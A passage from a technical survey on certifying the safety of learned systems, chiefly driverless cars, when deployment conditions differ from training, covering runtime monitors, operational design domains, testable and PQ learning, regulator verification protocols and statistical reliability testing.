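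The product estimates whether the proof applies, which differs from whether the system will be safe. A car may stop safely on a road outside its model. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also need limits on how often the system stays safe when the model or its assumptions fail. If those probabilities are at most e₁ and e₂, and the combined monitor's calibration error is at most e₃, its average error as a predictor of safety is at most

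e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

Tests of the method used two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than the verified model allowed. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33 per cent chance that one of its fins would jam.

One way to score such a monitor is by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen safe case higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, they scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the product scored 0.82. But in the worst range of confidence values, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems, which makes it far too inaccurate for a certificate, though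 still useful for an early warning.

The results also depend on the calibration data. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated their monitors on half of the runs and tested them on the other half, so fins jammed about equally often in both. If fins jammed much more often at sea, an output of 0.8 might no longer mean an 80 per cent chance, for the same reason that a blur in an image means something different where pedestrians are rare. A monitor meant to detect a mismatch between training and deployment can therefore depend on calibration data that match deployment. Statistical alarms for distribution shift have a related problem, and Ruchkin and colleagues add that it is often unclear how much an unusual image, such as one of a stop sign, weakens a guarantee against collisions.

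### Assumptions that nobody states

Engineers can monitor an assumption only if somebody has identified it. A survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers identify assumptions. It collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, the study of checks and interventions during operation.

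Li and colleagues gave each assumption one or more subject labels. Of these labels, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling, such as the form of the equations or how well they fit the machine. Only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception together, and 7.1 per cent concerned the environment and other agents in it. Papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, even when the systems contained them, and most treated a network as just another mathematical function.

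Safety guarantees were the most common kind, at 27 per cent, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of their support than of the support for performance guarantees. This is worrying for a car whose safety depends on a camera, because a paper may prove that the car brakes in time for every pedestrian in its model without specifying how many real pedestrians the detector has to find.

Li and colleagues included only papers with explicit guarantees in their survey, and they caution that authors may have left out assumptions because of page limits or writing conventions. Engineers may also document more in a real product than researchers do in a paper.

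Some papers show how to do better. One proves safety on the condition that at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, which a program can check by counting. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state similar limits on sensor noise and delays, state a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects, and report how their guarantees change as they loosen these limits.

### Monitoring an operational design domain

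For a whole car, the company would collect its assumptions in an operational design domain. A monitor then checks for the fourth sense of "match", in which deployment lies inside the declared conditions. For example, the monitor needs to detect whether it is raining now, but not whether rain is as common in the new city as in the old ones.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching such conditions to each component as a contract. Along with the label "pedestrian", a detector would report its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the prediction should be reliable. If those conditions failed, it would report "unknown", and the car could slow down.

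How well this works depends on the condition. A car can measure its speed directly and compare its location with a map. A light sensor gives a fair indication of daylight. Checking that pedestrians behave as they did in the training cities is much harder, and a car that has just arrived has no observations of the local pedestrians. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some verified properties are impossible to monitor directly, because they depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information that the system doesn't have. Others take too long to calculate.

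Engineers can train a monitor to recognise conditions that are hard to define. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites several studies that learn monitors for operational design domains. But if the monitor is a neural network that decides whether an image shows "normal daylight", its accuracy also depends on its training data. Another network added to check the monitor would have the same problem. A physical measurement, such as a thermometer reading that rules out ice, is more useful because it can fail independently of the camera network.

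The monitor also needs an independent source of information about the street. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that turn camera images into a structured description of objects and their positions, which a program can check against safety rules. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the described scene may satisfy every rule while the car drives towards that person, and the check will give no warning even though it is formally correct.

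Even so, an operational design domain lets the company make a much more modest claim, such as that the car drives itself only on mapped roads, in dry weather and below 50 km/h. This claim doesn't specify how pedestrians will behave, but a regulator can test whether the car obeys each limit. It is almost impossible for anyone outside the company to check a claim that the car works wherever the images resemble its training data.

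### A fallback that still works

In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller runs the system while a monitor checks it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when necessary. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with this design and notes that ModelPlex also checks whether the physical system fits the model. Zheng and colleagues list emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as possible fallbacks. The verified controller can be much less capable than the learned one, as long as it can keep the system safe.

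The fallback controller's proof has assumptions too, and they must still hold when the main controller's assumptions have failed. If a camera fails on a dry road, emergency braking is a good fallback because it doesn't rely on the camera. It was a poor fallback on the slippery road because both controllers relied on the same estimate of grip. Two controllers with different software can therefore fail together if they share an assumption about the environment.

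The other constraint is the time available to respond. An aircraft that is taxiing slowly can usually stop, and a tank can close its inlet. A car at 50 km/h that slows by 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If a pedestrian runs into the road eight metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time, even if the monitor immediately detects that the person is behaving outside the model. The company can lower the speed limit in the operational design domain until the car has enough time, but it must set that limit in advance. The limit therefore rests, like a proof from a world model, on an assumption about how suddenly people might step into the road.

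## Certifying accuracy from samples of the deployment data

A runtime monitor operates only once the cars are on the road. Before launch, the company could have people drive a few cars with the same cameras through the new city to collect a sample from the deployment distribution. Learning theorists, who study mathematically what algorithms can infer from examples, have shown that an algorithm can sometimes use such a sample to certify a model's accuracy in the new city, and can withhold certification otherwise.

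The easiest way to use the sample is to pay people to label it. The company can then apply the calculation for held-out images to the labelled images from the new city, without comparing the two cities. But labels can be expensive or slow to obtain. A hospital that predicts which patients will develop a disease may wait years to learn who did. Much of the theory therefore concerns a harder task, in which the algorithm has labelled examples from training but only unlabelled ones from deployment.

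### Why testing for identical distributions fails

One approach is to test whether the new images follow the same distribution as the training images. Suppose that engineers reduce each image to n yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark and whether the road is wet, and that all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely in training. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) point out in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that checking whether the combinations are also equally likely in deployment takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples. For n = 100, that is about 10¹⁵ samples, which a camera taking a thousand independent images a second would need about 36,000 years to collect.

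The reason is the same as in the birthday problem, the puzzle of how many people must be in a room before two of them probably share a birthday. Suppose that only half of the combinations, chosen at random, ever occur in the new city. The total variation distance is then 0.5, which is large. But until a combination repeats, the sample is a list of different random combinations and looks the same whether half of them are possible or all of them. The tester therefore needs repeats to detect the difference, and with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations these only become likely after about 2⁵⁰ samples.

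For arbitrary continuous data, no finite number of samples is enough. Suppose a city's images all come from a very long finite list. The distance between their distribution and a continuous training distribution is 1, because the training distribution gives the whole list a probability of zero. Yet for any sample size, if the list is long enough, the sample will almost never contain a repeated image that would reveal the difference.

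Some researchers avoid these results by letting the tester request samples that meet a chosen condition, or by assuming that both distributions have a simple, known structure. Neither approach helps the car company much, since it can't get street scenes on request and would need evidence for the assumed structure.

### Testing only for differences that certain rules can detect

Bun and colleagues instead limit the differences that the test has to find. They fix a class F of rules, each of which answers yes or no for every input, and define the *fooling distance* between distributions P and Q as

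the largest value of |P(f says yes) − Q(f says yes)| for any rule f in F.

If F contained every possible rule, this would be the total variation distance. With a smaller class, the tester can measure how often each rule outputs yes in the sample and reject if any frequency is too far from its training value.

The number of samples depends on the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of F, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules in F can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "the image is brighter than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can output yes for the darker of two images and no for the brighter one. Rules that output yes when a weighted sum of 100 features is positive have a VC dimension of 100.

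If the VC dimension is d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough to detect a fooling distance above ε. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 samples, up to a constant factor. If the company knows the training distribution only through footage, it needs a similar number of images from the old cities.

The class can be large enough to include every rule that a program of at most 1,000 bytes can compute. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ such programs, and producing every pattern on m inputs takes 2^m different rules, so the VC dimension is at most about 8,000. Under a million samples would then be enough for ε = 0.1, again up to constants. The obstacle is computing time, because nobody can run 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs.

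Bun and colleagues give a medical example. A researcher has records of patients with a disease and knows that the recorded features are uniformly distributed in the general population. The test determines whether any small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, picks out a group that is over-represented among the patients. If the test finds none, it rules out a large difference that such a tree could detect, though the patients may still differ from the population in other ways. "Match" here means that a given set of tests can find no difference.

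For the car company, the useful tests are those that bear on the detector's mistakes. Simplify its task to deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, and let h be the trained model. Suppose that some rule f in F gives the correct answer for every image in both the old and the new cities. The model is wrong exactly where it disagrees with f. Nobody knows which rule is f, but the company can check all the candidates. The *discrepancy* is the largest increase, for any rule g in F, in how often h disagrees with g when one moves from the training images to the new ones. Since f is one of the candidates,

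deployment error ≤ training error + discrepancy.

Estimating the discrepancy takes no labels, and the discrepancy can be small even when the total variation distance is close to 1. If the new city has completely different buildings, but they don't make the model disagree more often with any candidate rule, the bound hardly rises. This is a big improvement on the certificates that add the whole distance to the error.

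*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that the known algorithms for computing a discrepancy take exponential time even for simple classes, so it seeks an efficient test.

### A certificate or a refusal

In their framework, *testable learning with distribution shift*, an algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment examples. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a prediction rule. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

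- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, its rule has an error rate of at most ε in deployment.
- **Completeness:** if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the algorithm accepts.

Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by always rejecting. Soundness must hold for any deployment inputs, so nobody needs to choose a radius in advance.

The certificate covers the rule's error, not whether the new city matches the old ones. An algorithm may accept a city that looks nothing like the old ones if its rule works there. It may also reject a city where the rule would have worked, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the distributions are identical. No two cities are identical, so an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still reject every city where the company wants to drive.

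The guarantee also requires i.i.d. samples from the distribution that the cars will meet in deployment. If the camera cars kept to main roads on summer afternoons, the algorithm would certify accuracy only for those conditions. It cannot detect from the images that the drivers left out the side streets.

### Matching the moments

The main algorithm of Klivans and colleagues compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features. Suppose each feature is coded as 1 for yes and −1 for no, and that in training half of the images are dark and half show a wet road, independently of each other. Each feature then averages 0, and so does their product. If the new city has the same proportions but its roads are wet exactly when it is dark, each feature still averages 0, but the product averages 1. A test of single features would therefore miss a difference that a test of pairs would detect.

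The algorithm works as follows, for a chosen degree k:

1. Compute the average of every product of up to 2k features in the deployment sample.
2. Reject if any of these averages is too far from its value under the training distribution.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of degree k to the labelled training examples, and answer yes wherever p is positive.

To see why the rule then works in the new city, let f be the correct rule, with values 1 and −1. The proof needs two polynomials of degree k, a lower one p₋ and an upper one p₊, with

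p₋(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p₊(x) for every input x,

and with a small average squared gap between them in training. The algorithm doesn't have to find these polynomials. They only have to exist.

Because f lies between the two polynomials, its distance from p₋ is never more than the gap. It follows that

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p₋)² + 2(p₊ − p₋)².

Both terms on the right are polynomials of degree at most 2k, so their averages depend only on the moments that the algorithm has compared. Both averages are small in training, the first because p fits the labels well and the second by assumption. Since the moments match, both averages are also small in deployment. Wherever the algorithm's rule is wrong, p and f differ by at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average of (p − f)². The algorithm can therefore bound the error rate in deployment without any labels from the new city. If the two averages in deployment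 are 0.01 and 0.005, for example, the error rate is at most 3 per cent.

The cost rises quickly with the degree. For 100 yes-or-no features and k = 2, there are already about 4.1 million products to compare.

### Which rules an algorithm can certify

How high k must be depends on the class of rules and on the distribution of the training inputs. Klivans and colleagues obtained these results for d features, where O(·) hides constant factors and Õ(·) also hides logarithmic ones:

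| Class of rules | Training inputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules with a boundary through the origin | A standardised single-peaked ("log-concave") distribution | Polynomial time in d and 1/ε |
| All linear rules, if one of them is always correct | Standard Gaussian | d^(O(log 1/ε)) time |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over yes-or-no features | d^(O(log(s/ε))) time |
| Regions bounded by ℓ linear rules | Standard Gaussian or uniform | d^(Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²)) time |
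| Monotone rules | Uniform over yes-or-no features | At least 2^(0.04d) samples for large d |
| Convex sets | Standard Gaussian | At least 2^(0.04d) samples for large d |

A more direct method also exists for linear rules through the origin. The training data fix the direction of the boundary to within a small angle, so all the remaining candidates agree except on a thin wedge of inputs. The method counts how many deployment inputs fall in the wedge and rejects if there are too many.

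This fails for a linear rule whose boundary lies far from almost all the training inputs. If every training example has the answer "no", the algorithm can't learn the boundary's direction from them. It then uses moments to check that the deployment inputs are also concentrated near the centre, in which case "no" remains a safe answer.

A rule is monotone if changing a feature from no to yes never changes the answer from yes to no. A hazard warning should be monotone, because an extra hazard should never switch it off. The lower bound of 2^(0.04d) samples, where d is the number of features, comes to about a trillion at 1,000 features. Learning monotone rules without any shift takes only about 2^(√d) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. So an algorithm can learn some rules far more easily than it can certify them in a new environment.

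*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The networks predict a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. The proofs assume that extreme training inputs are sufficiently rare and that the correct answers are bounded in both training and deployment, but they assume nothing about the deployment inputs. The algorithms run in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units when the training inputs are suitably bounded.

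For deeper networks with more general units, their bound on the running time includes a factor of 2 raised to roughly k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With k = 100, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000 before constants and logarithms. A faster algorithm may exist, but a modern pedestrian detector is much larger than this example.

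Another problem is that the company wants to certify a detector it has already trained, but the algorithm certifies only a predictor that it fits itself, using a form of polynomial regression. It guarantees that this predictor does nearly as well as a good network would.

### When the correct answers differ

So far we have assumed that some rule in F is correct in both cities. If the old and new cities label a person pushing a bicycle differently, no such rule exists. Theorists measure this conflict by λ, the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in F can achieve. If images of people pushing bicycles make up the same 5 per cent of both distributions, every rule mislabels each of these images in one city or the other, so λ is at least 0.05.

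A bound that Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, uses as a starting point shows where λ enters. Let f be the rule that achieves λ. In deployment, the model h can be wrong only where it disagrees with f or where f is wrong. The rate of disagreement is at most its training value plus the discrepancy. In training, h and f can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

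deployment error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy.

If the training error is 2 per cent, the discrepancy is 3 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, the bound is 10 per cent. The company can estimate the training error from labelled footage and the discrepancy from unlabelled images, but estimating λ generally requires labels from deployment, as Stavropoulos notes.

Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. Two new cities could have exactly the same images as the old ones, with the same correct answers in the first city and every answer reversed in the second, as in Cho's example. Without labels from the new city, the algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so it must behave the same way. Completeness requires it to accept in the first city, and soundness requires its rule to be accurate there. It therefore accepts the same rule in the second city, where that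 rule is nearly always wrong and λ is 1. Formally, for any class that contains the opposite of each of its rules, no algorithm can guarantee an error substantially below λ.

They call this case contrived, and complete reversal certainly is. A small λ is much more plausible, but even that can make the error bound too loose to be useful. Their general guarantee for the moment-matching algorithm is an error of at most 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100 per cent when λ = 0.05.

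Later guarantees are tighter. The standard one limits the error to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error of any rule in F. This limit can be loose even when there is no shift. If the best rule errs on 2 per cent of cases, λ is 4 per cent, because it counts the same errors in both training and deployment. The guarantee is then 6 per cent plus ε, whereas a test on held-out images would have shown an error of about 2 per cent.

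Stavropoulos removes opt by requiring the algorithm to meet a different condition. For every rule g in F, the model must disagree with g in deployment no more often than g is wrong in training, up to a small ε. An algorithm can check this without deployment labels. Applying the condition to the rule that achieves λ gives a deployment error of at most λ + ε, or 4 per cent plus ε in the example. The value of λ is still an assumption about the correct labels in the new city. The company could test that assumption by labelling images there, but with enough labels it could measure the detector's error directly and wouldn't need the theorem. Direct measurement is probably the better use of its money for pedestrians, since almost anyone can recognise them in a photograph.

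### Refusing single images

Rejecting a whole city because of its trams seems wasteful if the detector works well on streets without them. In *PQ learning*, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the algorithm outputs a rule that may decline to answer on individual inputs. P is the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, state the two requirements:

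- under Q, the probability that the rule answers and is wrong is at most ε;
- under P, the probability that it declines to answer is at most ε.

The company cares about refusals in the new city, but no algorithm can guarantee few refusals there, because the new city may have nothing in common with the old ones. Refusals are therefore counted on the training data. The refusal rate in deployment is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, so the car may refuse a few images in a similar city and nearly all of them in a very different one.

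The first requirement also allows a high error rate on the images the detector answers, provided it answers few of them. If ε is 2 per cent and the detector answers on only 5 per cent of the new city's images, it could be wrong on 40 per cent of those and still meet the requirement.

An algorithm can't always decide what to refuse by training a second classifier to recognise images that clearly come from the new city. Kalai and Kanade show this with an example of four points. The training inputs are a point u and its opposite −u, and the new city adds another pair, v and −v. The candidate rules are straight lines through the origin, with yes on one side and no on the other. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the algorithm has to refuse the new pair. The second classifier would need a line with the old pair on one side and the new pair on the other, but every line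 through the origin separates a point from its opposite.

The Slice-and-Dice algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier and splits the inputs into those it labels yes and those it labels no. Each part contains one point from each pair, and a line can separate those points. The algorithm then repeatedly trains classifiers within each part to find and refuse inputs that clearly come from deployment, while refusing few training inputs.

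*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials for a similar purpose. Among inputs with the same predicted answer, its algorithm looks for a polynomial that takes large values much more often in deployment than in training. It refuses the inputs where the polynomial is large, then searches again. It was the first efficient PQ learning algorithm for several classes of rules, including any combination of a fixed number of linear rules when the training inputs have a single-peaked distribution of the kind in the table.

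They also address the weakness in completeness through *tolerant* testable learning, where the algorithm must accept whenever the training and deployment inputs are close in total variation distance, even if they aren't identical. Their methods achieve this for the same broad family of rules, so an algorithm can no longer reject a city over a trivial difference.

But noisy or conflicting labels still weaken the guarantee. Suppose that the best joint rule errs on 1 per cent of training cases and 1 per cent of deployment cases, that no rule does better in training, and that the detector may refuse 10 per cent of training images. Their bound on wrong answers in deployment is then 21 per cent plus ε, because it divides the training error by the permitted refusal rate.

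All these efficient algorithms assume something about the distribution of the training inputs, and real camera footage is neither Gaussian nor uniform. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that some such assumption is necessary. Without one, an efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects whole cities could be converted into an efficient PQ learner. For linear rules, that would solve a learning problem that has been open for decades and that most experts believe is intractable. They also show that linear rules don't need the assumption if, before receiving data from the new city, the algorithm can get the correct answers to inputs it chooses.

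*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning, including the option to refuse, to sequences of decisions. In *selective imitation learning*, a system copies demonstrated behaviour and may stop when its surroundings respond differently from before. As with the fallback controllers, this helps a car only if stopping is safe at that moment.

### Evidence from a party nobody trusts

A regulator usually has less data than the company. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with few resources questions a powerful prover who may be lying. In 2018, Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur applied this idea to data distributions, with a prover who knows the whole distribution and a verifier who can only draw samples from it.

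Proving that two distributions differ is much easier than proving that they match. Suppose the company wants to show that the new city's images differ from the old ones. The regulator secretly tosses a coin to choose a city, draws an image from it, and asks the company which city the image came from. A prover who knows both distributions can be right 60 per cent of the time if their total variation distance is 0.2, but no prover can do better than 50 per cent if they are identical. The number of rounds needed to tell these cases apart does not depend on how many kinds of image there are. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) prove results of this type in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, including one in which two provers each know only their own distribution.

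However, even with a prover who knows everything, the regulator still needs on the order of √k samples to verify that a distribution over k outcomes matches the uniform distribution. An honest prover would give the answers that fit a uniform distribution, and the regulator can work these out alone. If exchanging messages with a prover made the test possible with fewer samples, the regulator could play both roles and run the test alone, which the birthday argument rules out. For 100 yes-or-no features, the regulator again needs about 10¹⁵ samples.

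A prover can help with some other quantities. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), estimating how many of N possible outcomes a distribution actually produces takes nearly N samples, but verifying a prover's figure takes only about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million possible outcomes, that is roughly a thousand samples instead of a million.

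The regulator may care only about the error rate, which is much easier to verify. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) describe a simple protocol for this in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. To check a claimed rate to within a tolerance g, the regulator collects on the order of 1/g² fresh images from the new city and sends them to the company. The company runs the detector on all of them, has people label them and reports which ones the detector got wrong. The regulator then rechecks on the order of 1/g images, chosen at random.

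This works because the company would have to falsify many entries to change the rate significantly. With g = 0.01 and 10,000 images, it would have to misreport at least 100 images to shift the rate by one percentage point. If the regulator rechecks 300 images, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Honest annotators may also disagree, and the more elaborate protocols allow for this if the tolerance is more than twice the average disagreement.

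The labels come from the new city, so λ doesn't enter the guarantee. The regulator still has to collect the images itself. Couteau and colleagues prove that conversation can't reduce the number of images needed below the order of 1/g², unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. They acknowledge that fresh, independent samples of real use are very hard to guarantee.

Computer-generated images are much cheaper, because the regulator needs to generate only about 1/g of them. But the certificate then covers only the generator's images. Extending it to real streets requires a separate bound τ on the total variation distance between the two, which the protocol doesn't supply. Even a small τ can leave rare groups unprotected. If τ is 0.01, the overall error rate in the real city is within one percentage point of the rate for generated images. For people in wheelchairs, if they appear in 5 per cent of the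 generated images, the bound is 50 percentage points.

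## Probabilistic assurance from tests and operating experience

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of new aircraft to be extremely rare, and the manufacturer has to justify its confidence that they will be. Regulators do not require proof that future weather will match past weather. Many safety engineers think learned systems need the same treatment, and that the aim should be *probabilistic assurance*, a justified degree of confidence that the failure rate is below a stated bound, rather than certainty about the environment.

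In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues contrast this "probabilistic" view with a "binary" one, in which engineers establish exactly where a system is safe and then trust it within that boundary. They think the binary view may work for traditional systems that behave simply and predictably. For a learned system in an open environment such as a city, they consider it infeasible to guarantee that no failures will occur, and they aim for a statistical guarantee instead.

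### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. A trial might be one image, one mile or one hour. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a run would have had a probability of only 5 per cent:

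(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). So np is about ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If the pedestrian detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 images, the company can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence, it would need about 4,600 images without a mistake. "95 per cent confident" means that a detector with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is below one in 1,000, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

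The company can run the trials in the new city, so the old cities don't matter here, but the trials still have to match later operation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, attaches to such tests. The first is that the test data have the same distribution as the demands the system meets in operation. Others are that the tests are independent and that someone can reliably detect every failure.

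### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target in the field is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just meets this target has about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft is likely to have many such systems.

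By the 3/n rule, showing from tests alone that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The average wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a much weaker criterion. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, still about 115,000 years.

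Engineers could also fix each fault as tests reveal it and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because tests tend to reveal the faults that cause the most frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In their data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold.

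Modest reliability targets are much easier to demonstrate. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the reactor shutdown computer at Britain's Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. About 4,600 tests without a failure are enough for 99 per cent confidence in that claim.

Road deaths lie between these cases. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* uses the American rate in 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

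*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list message in which Strigini defends this conclusion but says it assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. If the company changes the software or moves to another city halfway through, it can't simply add the miles together.

### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3/n rule leaves out what engineers know about the design, which *Bayesian inference* can include. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

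*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suppose that before road testing an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, the engineers' target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the company's claim that the failure rate is at most p, a weaker bound than ε.

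For a run without failures, this worst-case prior gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε. It gives the remaining 1 − θ to a rate just above p, because a car that only narrowly misses the bound is the unsafe car most likely to pass. After n failure-free miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If p is the human death rate and the target ε is 100 times lower, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The lower mileage is plausible because the driving only has to roughly double the assessor's odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 10 per cent needs 476 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

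Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on verification of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without relying on machine learning. They show that, with only this prior knowledge, no amount of driving supports a claim stricter than ε.

A failure changes the calculation greatly. In one example, after 43 deaths, the company wants to show that its cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion, even for an assessor who began 90 per cent confident. Under the worst-case prior, a safe car would now be almost perfect, so each death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

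Records that omit the type of failure can hide this effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum only for the overall failure rate. If the log records only that one failure occurred, enough later successes can restore the assessor's confidence. But if it also records the type, conservative confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. With a justified minimum rate for each type of failure, confidence can recover.

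Long failure-free runs can also mislead if the trials aren't independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that, as the run lengthens, conservative confidence rises, peaks and then declines towards zero. A plausible reason is that a very long run of successes starts to look like the same easy test repeated many times.

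### When operation differs from the tests

Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what happens to the zero-failure bound when the test conditions occur in the wrong proportions. They divide demands into classes. Let nᵢ be the number of failure-free tests in class i, qᵢ the unknown failure probability in that class, and pᵢ the share of operation that belongs to it. At 95 per cent confidence, the tests limit the failure probabilities to approximately

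n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ 3.

The failure rate in operation is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …. In the worst case, all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of operation, so

failure rate in operation ≤ 3 × (largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

If the proportions match, pᵢ/nᵢ is one divided by the total number of tests for every class, and the bound is 3/n again.

Their numerical example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with six in the rarest. Suppose the classes are kinds of street scene and the rarest is streets with trams. If the new city has the same proportions as the tests, the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. If trams appear in 10.2 per cent of scenes there instead of 0.2 per cent, the bound rises to 4 per cent.

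The total variation distance between the two sets of proportions is 0.10, so adding it to the error would give a bound of about 10 per cent. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound is lower because the six successful tests give some evidence about trams. But it assumes that the new city's trams are no harder to handle than those in the tests, and that the list of classes is complete, since the system might fail every time on a class with no tests.

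Extra tests help if engineers know which classes need them. If any one class's share of operation might rise by up to ten percentage points, 300 more tests of the rarest class reduce the worst-case increase from 40-fold to 2.3-fold. Another 300 tests in every class, 50 per cent more testing overall, restore the original bound. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring how often each class occurs in operation, recalculating the risk when the proportions change and running more tests if necessary.

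Zhao and colleagues consider a car that moves from City A to City B without a list of classes. Instead, the assessor states a confidence φ that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles in City A that justified 95 per cent confidence there:

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death needed in City B |
|---|---|
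| 100 per cent | None |
| 99 per cent | About 19 million |
| 80 per cent | About 170 million |

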